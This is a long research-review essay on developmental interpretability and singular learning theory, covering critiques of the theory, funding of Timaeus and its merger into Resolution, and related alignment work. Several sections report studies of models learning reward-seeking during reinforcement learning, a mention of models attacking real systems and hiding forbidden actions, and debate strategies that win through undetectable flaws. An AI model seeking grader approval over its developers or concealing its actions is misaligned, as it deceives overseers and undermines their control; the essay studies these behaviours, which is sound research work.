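The 2025 edition of Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical AI safety research, puts learning dynamics and developmental interpretability under white-box safety, its category for research that looks inside models. It labels their general approach "cognitive" and their target "worst case". Those two labels define the alignment corner of Ngo's grid, so by this classification the work is about as central to alignment as research can be.

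That placement fits the theory of impact, in which researchers catch deceptiveness as it forms, better than it fits the measurements. The learning coefficient is calculated from a loss averaged over many examples, and a model that misbehaves on one input in ten million has almost the same average loss as one that never does. Researchers can instead measure the coefficient on chosen data, as Wang and colleagues did with computer code, but they have to know which data to choose.

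Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on this full time, but its category is broader than the programme Timaeus founded. Six of the 12 outputs it lists are about singular learning theory, and Hoogland or Murfet contributed to five of those. The others include a study by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut of how a language model's representations of grammar and meaning emerge in pretraining, and one by Kang and others on generalisation in reasoning. The estimate may therefore include people who would not call themselves alignment researchers.

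The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* is about whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Its main text is about 130 pages long. The survey gives about ten pages to learning dynamics, including sections on forecasting a model's behaviour and intervening in its training, and lists developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations. One co-author is Naomi Saphra, who proposed studying networks as they develop before the 2023 agenda. The local learning coefficient has its own heading only in a mathematical appendix, in an entry of about a page between the basics of causal inference and of information theory. So the survey treats the study of training as a substantial part of interpretability, but treats the local learning coefficient, which singular learning theory contributed, as technical background.

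Inclusion in this survey is weak evidence that research has a safety purpose, because the survey includes research mainly for its method. Its history of mechanistic interpretability goes back to work from the 1980s and 1990s on what small networks represent, and it counts much of that work as part of the field even though the work predates the field's name.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues argue that a general science of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics. Nearly all 14 are at universities and research institutes, and two of them, Eric Michaud and Blake Bordelon, had earlier co-written papers on grokking.

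Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, and limits that make a network easier to analyse, such as the lazy and rich limits of training. They also point to simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data. They briefly discuss singular learning theory and developmental interpretability alongside other perspectives on the science of deep learning, such as classical learning theory, information theory and neuroscience. They give far more space to mechanistic interpretability, which they want to be the biology of deep learning, with learning mechanics as its physics.

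This classifies the work by subject and moves it a long way across Ngo's grid. Simon and colleagues want to describe coarse statistics of training, and they prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees. Such a theory is close to the science of optimisation, which Ngo placed at the opposite end from alignment.

Safety is still one of their three reasons for wanting a theory, along with scientific curiosity and better engineering. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory of training could support interpretability. Their practical goals include less trial and error in choosing training settings, predictive tools for designing datasets, and rigorous foundations for AI safety. Patterning also aims to design datasets by prediction. Theorists who work mainly on something other than alignment therefore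 already want one of the things the alignment version promises, which makes it more likely that someone would have attempted it anyway.

### Are the insights new, and are they about singularities?

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that reverse-engineered modular addition, has been more sceptical of deep learning theory. His post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) discusses a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly labelled pictures, and the networks memorised the labels. One reached 95.2% accuracy on the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same kind of network generalises well when trained in the same way on correct labels, so no measure of complexity that ignores the data can explain why it generalises.

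This objection does not apply to the learning coefficient, because the coefficient depends on the data as well as the network. In the hackathon project on modular addition, for example, the estimated coefficient was much higher for networks that had memorised random tables than for networks that had learned to add.

In the comments, Chan proposed that any theory meant to explain large parts of deep learning should either offer a clear new insight that sets it apart from pre-2019 learning theory or produce experiments interesting enough to overcome people's doubts. Chan credited proponents of singular learning theory with several such insights, including that the older theory used the wrong notion of generalisation and failed to account for degeneracies, the directions in which a network's parameters can move without changing the loss.

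Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the hackathon project's two authors, replied that these insights are "much older and standard" and in general have nothing to do with singularities. Chan thanks Vaintrob and mentions the comment in a follow-up post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

Vaintrob has a good case about the age of the ideas. Other commenters on Chan's post pointed out that a standard 2014 textbook already covered two approaches that avoid the problem Zhang and colleagues exposed, and that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had made clear that models with too many parameters can generalise if one does the full Bayesian calculation. Watanabe's own theorems date from the 1990s. But they were new to most deep learning researchers, and Chan may have been giving credit for that.

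It is harder to say whether the insights depend on singularities, and the answer affects more of the programme. The argument is set out in an earlier essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, by Vaintrob, who is identifiable because he mentions writing the modular addition paper with Panickssery. He accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that they describe networks of realistic size, for two reasons.

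The theorems of singular learning theory keep the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples grows without limit. In a network with very many parameters, the errors at any realistic amount of data could be enormous. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

The other is that the singularity has to be exact. A small change to the two-weight loss w₁²w₂² shows the difficulty. That loss has λ = 1/2. Suppose that the network cannot match its data quite so neatly, and the true excess loss is

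w₁²w₂² + 0.001(w₁² + w₂²)

This function curves upwards in every direction from its lowest point, so the model is no longer singular there and λ = 1, as for any regular model with two parameters. With 100 examples, the relevant tolerance is about 0.01, but the extra term is at most 0.002 when both weights are between −1 and 1, so the volume of good settings shrinks much as it did before. It shrinks at the rate the theorem gives only with many more than a million examples.

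The example supports Vaintrob's objection, since the exact theorem gives the wrong answer for a learner with 100 examples. It also suggests why measurements of the coefficient can still be informative. They respond to the slack at the scale of measurement, even if that slack would disappear with unlimited data.

Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory's predictions fail. In one, a network learns modular addition with a squared-error loss, and mean field theory correctly predicts its free energy. To a first approximation, each hidden unit's weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, and the leading term of the free energy depends on an integral over that distribution. Watanabe's λ is always rational, because every candidate for it has the form (h + 1)/(2k). In this network, the leading term is not rational, and no single singular point in parameter space controls it.

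The other case concerns deep linear networks that multiply two matrices to reproduce a target matrix. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on the same family of networks. Singular learning theory makes a special prediction when some of the target's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, most of the singular values instead fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between about 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap at which to cut them off. According to Vaintrob, replacing the small ones with zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate at which it grows with the amount of data.

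He is still enthusiastic about Timaeus's experiments. He praises Baker and colleagues' work on susceptibilities and the work on attention heads, but says that none of these are "properly SLT results". They use quantities from thermodynamics, such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity (the physical counterpart of the estimated learning coefficient), and rely on standard links between thermodynamics, information theory and Bayesian learning. Watanabe discovered some of those links while studying singular models, but they hold more widely. Ji and colleagues later found that the estimator mostly counts directions of ordinary curvature close to the trained weights, which fits this view.

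If Vaintrob is right, most of the published experiments still hold, but the programme has a much weaker claim to be distinct. It becomes a branch of the statistical physics of learning, which Simon and colleagues describe as a tradition with classical roots. His criticism would weaken arguments that use Watanabe's formula directly more than it would weaken the measurements. For example, the position paper's inequality for dangerous shortcuts compares only the leading terms of the free energy, so it is of little use if other terms are larger at realistic amounts of data. Whether the research aims at alignment is a separate question, since a physicist can measure a susceptibility for the same safety reasons as a geometer.

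In the comments on Chan's follow-up, this came close to becoming a testable disagreement. A commenter who works on singular learning theory denied that it is a theory of infinite data, arguing that physicists use expansions of this kind all the time and that only experiments can show how early they become accurate. A collaborator of Vaintrob's replied that one can also reason about the sizes of the terms or work out particular cases, and guessed that networks usually generalise well before the terms that the theory treats as leading become the largest. The collaborator asked whether the commenter would bet against this guess.

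The clean experiment by Chen and colleagues does not settle the disagreement, which is about networks with more parameters than examples, because their network had only 18 parameters. The two commenters agreed that the theory does not yet explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalise, a point Murfet had already conceded to Skalse in 2023.

Chan ended up slightly more optimistic about deep learning theory, mostly because of mean field theory. When the output of a very wide network with N hidden units is multiplied by 1/√N, each parameter moves so little in training that the network is "lazy", meaning it doesn't learn features. Mean field theory multiplies by 1/N instead, which lets the parameters move far enough for the network to learn features. Related work by Greg Yang produced a rule for carrying good training settings over from narrow networks to wide ones. Chan calls this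 the main concrete application of deep learning theory, though probably not its main application to safety. Chan used to suggest singular learning theory as a possibility to mathematically inclined newcomers who asked what to study, but now mentions mean field theory and Yang's work first.

### Learning theory with misalignment as its subject

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, also studies training dynamics, starting from a kind of misbehaviour. Some of its authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but only those at Apollo, which tests models for scheming, endorse the wider agenda. The paper examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning, and which training pressures make misaligned traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those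 pressures quantitatively, whereas verbal arguments have dominated the subject.

One trait that worries them is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please whatever grades it, whether or not that is what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo and OpenAI, tested the hypothesis that reinforcement learning is its main cause. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a training run that included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else, then checked which one it tried to please. Copies from later in the run sided with the grader more. The effect may not be general, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

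The mathematics behind this line of work comes from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form for a model's answers, the average of a trait T changes at a rate proportional to

Cov(T, R)

where R is the reward. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that do.

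Suppose half of a model's answers succeed, and the model mentions its grader in 30% of the successful answers and 10% of the failures. It then mentions the grader in 20% of all answers, and the covariance between success and mentioning the grader is 0.05. If training raises the success rate to two-thirds and changes nothing else, the model will mention its grader in 23.3% of answers, although nobody rewarded it for doing so.

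The researchers first tested the equation on a very simple learner that chose from a fixed list of actions. The trait rose when they correlated it with quality and fell when they made the correlation negative, and the equation closely matched the curves. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions showed it.

The formula closely resembles the susceptibility, χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). Both describe how the average of a quantity changes when some possibilities become more probable, and the change depends on how that quantity varies with whatever is being favoured. In the susceptibility, a change in the data makes some settings of a network's weights more probable, while in the Price equation the reward makes some answers more probable. The two programmes differ far more in what they measure than in their mathematics. Baker and colleagues measured how attention heads respond to different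 kinds of text, while Apollo and its collaborators measure traits whose spread would itself be a safety problem.

Nothing in the equations limits them to bad traits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes how it trained its own model, borrows from population genetics in the same way. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score Ā above average, then each batch of training increases the behaviour's log-weight by

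κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 therefore gains as much per batch as one in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1. A related equation for the reward itself, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The developer also used the approach to predict how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. One theory thus forecasts how much better a model will get at its tasks and how much worse it will behave, much as Hoogland's formula Alignment ⊆ Capabilities would lead one to expect.

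Even so, starting from a question about misalignment leads to different hypotheses. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, examines when training should select for thinking about reward over habits that earn it. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A plausible reason is that a habit suited to one task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards earns reward on every task. In the model, even a very small initial tendency towards reward-seeking can win out if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each time the initial tendency falls by a given factor, the diversity needed rises by a roughly fixed factor.

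Someone studying generalisation for its own sake would probably welcome varied training and have little reason to ask this. The hypothesis is also easier to connect to a decision than a change in the learning coefficient, because developers choose how varied their training environments are. But it comes from a toy model, and the o3 experiment followed a single training run without varying the diversity of the training.

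### Sorting by payoff

The interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have begun to choose research by how soon it might help. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress with experiments. Nanda had earlier helped make the case for complete reverse-engineering with the modular addition project.

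Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

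Developmental interpretability fares worse under this criterion than in the surveys. The 2023 agenda began with six months of checks on networks that had no safety problems, and more than three years later researchers are still debating what the estimated coefficient measures. A team that needed results within 18 months would have had little reason to choose this agenda.

But Lindsey is still interested in the programme's questions. The team still lists basic research on how models think and generalise among its priorities, and it wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root causes. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did something similar when they traced a side effect in their reward model to particular training pairs.

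## Funding, and the move into Resolution in 2026

Philanthropists put far more money into theory while the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned to work that could produce useful results quickly. Timaeus started in 2023 with about $145,000. Less than three years later, its leaders helped found an organisation with a grant of up to $160 million. Over the same period, singular learning theory became a smaller part of what the funders said they were paying for.

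### What the early funders paid for

Timaeus received its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023 through Manifund's regranting programme, which gives chosen individuals a budget to award as they see fit. The money came from four of these regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch (Manifund, 2026). In their proposal on Manifund, the researchers expected to learn by the end of the work whether developmental interpretability "has legs", rather than to produce a safety tool. They also promised a confidential assessment of whether the research could advance AI capabilities. It was reasonable to spend $143,000 to find out whether the approach was promising, even if the research programme was a long shot.

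Manifund now presents the grant as one of its successes. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, which Richardson describes as "low-confidence hot takes", credits the grant with speeding up the research by months. Manifund's 2026 appeal to donors points out that Timaeus grew and later merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. This shows that later funders agreed with the first ones, but not all of them judged independently. Manifund thinks public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more money from another funder, SFF. Hubinger was also an adviser to Timaeus.

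By early 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. Much of this probably came from Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants, totalling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy recommended that January. The stated reason is that Timaeus wanted to understand how training data and architecture determine the way models generalise, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". Open Philanthropy was funding learning theory in the hope that it would later benefit alignment, a more modest aim than Timaeus's own promise, made at about the same time, to improve the safety of frontier models within a year.

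Timaeus told supporters that it had verified basic predictions of the theory, scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters, and clarified how the research could help with safety. It acknowledged that verifying the predictions did not show any benefit for safety. It also reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates even in large models, so the computation required no longer looked prohibitive. But Timaeus had not shown what those estimates meant in large models. Consistent estimates can still measure the wrong quantity, and the later test by Ji and colleagues raised that doubt.

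### Academic money for similar research

Learning theory does not depend on alignment funders. Japan's education ministry paid for some of Watanabe's early work, and Harvard, the US National Science Foundation and others helped fund Kumar and colleagues' work explaining grokking. A university group could plausibly have raised Timaeus's first $145,000 from ordinary academic sources. But it might have struggled to raise $2.5 million a year for a full-time team with its own engineers, at least for a theory that most deep learning researchers had ignored.

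Academics can also get alignment money for research on learning in general. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. They will test an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is designed to follow a probability distribution they can calculate. It would replace ordinary gradient descent, so they would not have to ask, as researchers at Timaeus do, how closely gradient descent resembles a Bayesian learner.

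They say they hope to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", which is also the central concern of Timaeus's position paper. But they will also test whether changing transformers' attention blocks makes training faster and improves performance. Ngo would place most research on optimisers far from alignment, and a team that only wanted better optimisers could easily have proposed this project.

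The selection process also gave applicants a reason to explain how their work would help with safety. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and worked with the shortlisted applicants to clarify their theories of change. This probably improved the projects, but it also means a clear statement of purpose in a funded proposal is weak evidence of why the researchers chose the subject.

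These grants are much smaller than the $160 million Resolution received from Coefficient Giving. Even if the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each. A science agency seems very unlikely to give a new organisation $160 million for learning theory, and Coefficient Giving's grant was not for learning theory alone.

### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and members of UK AISI's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent. The founders included Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two weeks later they announced a new name, Resolution, after learning that a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to a proof method in logic and partly to the resolution of singularities, the change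 of coordinates that Watanabe used to calculate learning coefficients.

Timaeus no longer operates separately. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* states that it has merged into Resolution.

Resolution's founders write in their launch post that several nonprofits work on alignment theory, but that none has yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". Those nonprofits include Timaeus, so the founders accept that their own earlier work had not changed how companies build their most capable models. They do not regard Timaeus as a failure, since they also praise it in the post as one of the few groups to connect pure theory to applications in models with a billion parameters.

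The founders attributed much of this to small size, since small nonprofits struggle to pay for the engineering that frontier-scale work requires. They were arguing for a large organisation, so they had a reason to favour this explanation. It probably accounts for some of the safety projects that Timaeus never completed, but it does not explain the doubts about what the estimated learning coefficient measures or the missing link between the posterior and gradient descent. More engineers might help to resolve those problems, but the problems may also turn out to be limits of the theory.

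The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. In July, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. It does not depend on scientific results or on companies adopting them, though such a condition would be hard to write for research this uncertain. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant.

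In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it was moving so quickly because its leaders think AI could transform the world within a few years. They also expect other donors to bring much more money into the field, and want organisations to be ready to use it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It describes the $160 million for a new organisation led by Irving, which is "scaling rigorous alignment research", as its largest AI safety grant ever.

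That description does not mention singular learning theory, and neither announcement sets aside any of the money for it. The grant is therefore good evidence that Coefficient Giving trusts the founders and wants more alignment theory, but much weaker evidence about whether Timaeus's results persuaded the funder.

### One bet among several

Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research at once, any of which may fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Irving listed the first six: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Singular learning theory is only part of the learning theory work, which also includes other theories of deep learning.

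In 2025 Timaeus hoped to work backwards from the behaviour people want to the training data that would produce it. The founders of Resolution now write that the theory "cannot itself provide the full picture". It might identify when intervening in training would most influence a model's behaviour, but it would not tell us what that behaviour should be.

The patterning experiments had the same limitation, because their settings came from a benchmark or a known set of correct answers. Nobody has either of these for the plans of a system more capable than the people checking it.

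Resolution hopes that scalable oversight will fill this gap. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems, usually with help from other AI systems, when people cannot reliably check the work themselves. In debate, a method that Irving helped develop, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If honest arguments win, developers can reward the winner without working out the answer themselves.

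Debate has problems of its own, and the founders think a theory of learning could help with them. Irving described an experiment that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the solutions. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. Models could win the same way if they learn to build such arguments before they learn to find the mistakes in them. Learning theory studies which skills a model learns and in what order.

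Another problem is that training might never reach an equilibrium, a situation in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. A proof that every equilibrium of a debate is safe would not help in that case. The founders want to use learning theory and game theory to predict where training will end up.

These questions are much more closely related to misalignment than anything in Timaeus's early experiments. But answering them requires predicting where gradient descent goes and which solutions neural networks tend to learn, which is what singular learning theory is worst at. The reinforcement learning experiment by Elliott and colleagues involved one agent looking for cheese, not two models trained against each other.

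The two arguments for Resolution's approach are also in some tension. If each of six independent bets has a 10% chance of success, and one success is enough, the overall chance of success is about 47%. But if singular learning theory can help only when scalable oversight also succeeds, the chance that both succeed is 1%. The founders reply, in effect, that partial successes can fill each other's gaps, so neither area has to solve its whole problem. This is plausible, but it makes learning theory's value depend on progress in other areas.

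Irving wants theory because companies collect their evidence from models that people can still supervise, and those models may behave differently once they become superhuman. He gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it did so fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems. The developers could find this failure by asking for a poem, but Irving worries about failures that nobody can safely test for in advance. Greenblatt wanted the theory's supporters to address the same kind of case.

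One of Irving's ideas, so far only a suggestion, is close to the original 2023 agenda for developmental interpretability. Researchers would train a small model many times from different points and save perhaps 1,000 copies, which would form a branching map of the good and bad outcomes that training can lead to. If the map showed when a run was likely to branch, developers could supervise it most closely then. Finding the critical moments in training was also a goal of the 2023 agenda, but Irving's version starts with good and bad outcomes.

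### Automated research

The founders also expect AI to do much of the work. They argue that theory is easier to automate than experiments because proofs can be checked, which makes it easier to tell real from apparent progress. Shortly before the founders wrote the launch post, AI models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The founders also argue that theory and experiment would provide two separate ways to filter out bad ideas.

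Singular learning theory should benefit from this more than most alignment research, since it has precise theorems and a long list of open problems. For example, AI could work out learning coefficients for many more architectures. But a checked proof about an idealised learner does not show that the learner resembles a real network. The founders acknowledge that their theories will be toys and that even a formal proof will need experiments to support it. They also say that someone has to choose which theorems are worth proving, that models are worse at this than the best researchers, and that automation may not work in time.

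Automation also does not give alignment researchers an advantage over everyone else, because AI companies can use the same models to develop theories of training that make their systems more capable. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether each result could be misused.

### Plans and first responses

Shortly before the merger, Timaeus was recruiting researchers to scale susceptibilities to frontier models and did not require them to know singular learning theory in detail. In August, Hoogland wrote that the team was continuing research inspired by its earlier project on simplicity and deceptive alignment. Resolution was about six months old in December 2026, so its own papers are not yet a fair test.

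Early responses were mostly friendly. Jack Clark welcomed the launch in *Import AI 461* because he thinks better alignment techniques will be needed before AI systems start to build their successors. He also valued the new organisation's independence, which would let it warn about AI companies. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose methods the launch post criticises as reactive.

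The founders acknowledged one drawback, which is that Resolution will compete with other groups for alignment's few experienced researchers. Resolution's September job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. The founders do not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and they admit that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. Timaeus once hoped that, even if its theory failed, it would help alignment by drawing in mathematicians and physicists. Resolution can still attract senior ones, but it expects other organisations to do more of the training.

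A commenter on Resolution's launch post called the agenda "genuinely promising" but recommended adding research on what a powerful AI should be aligned to, because the answer affects everything else. The philosophy programme advertised in September includes that question. Its researchers will study what honesty means for a model and which moral theories should guide its behaviour, so part of the search for the settings will now happen outside learning theory.
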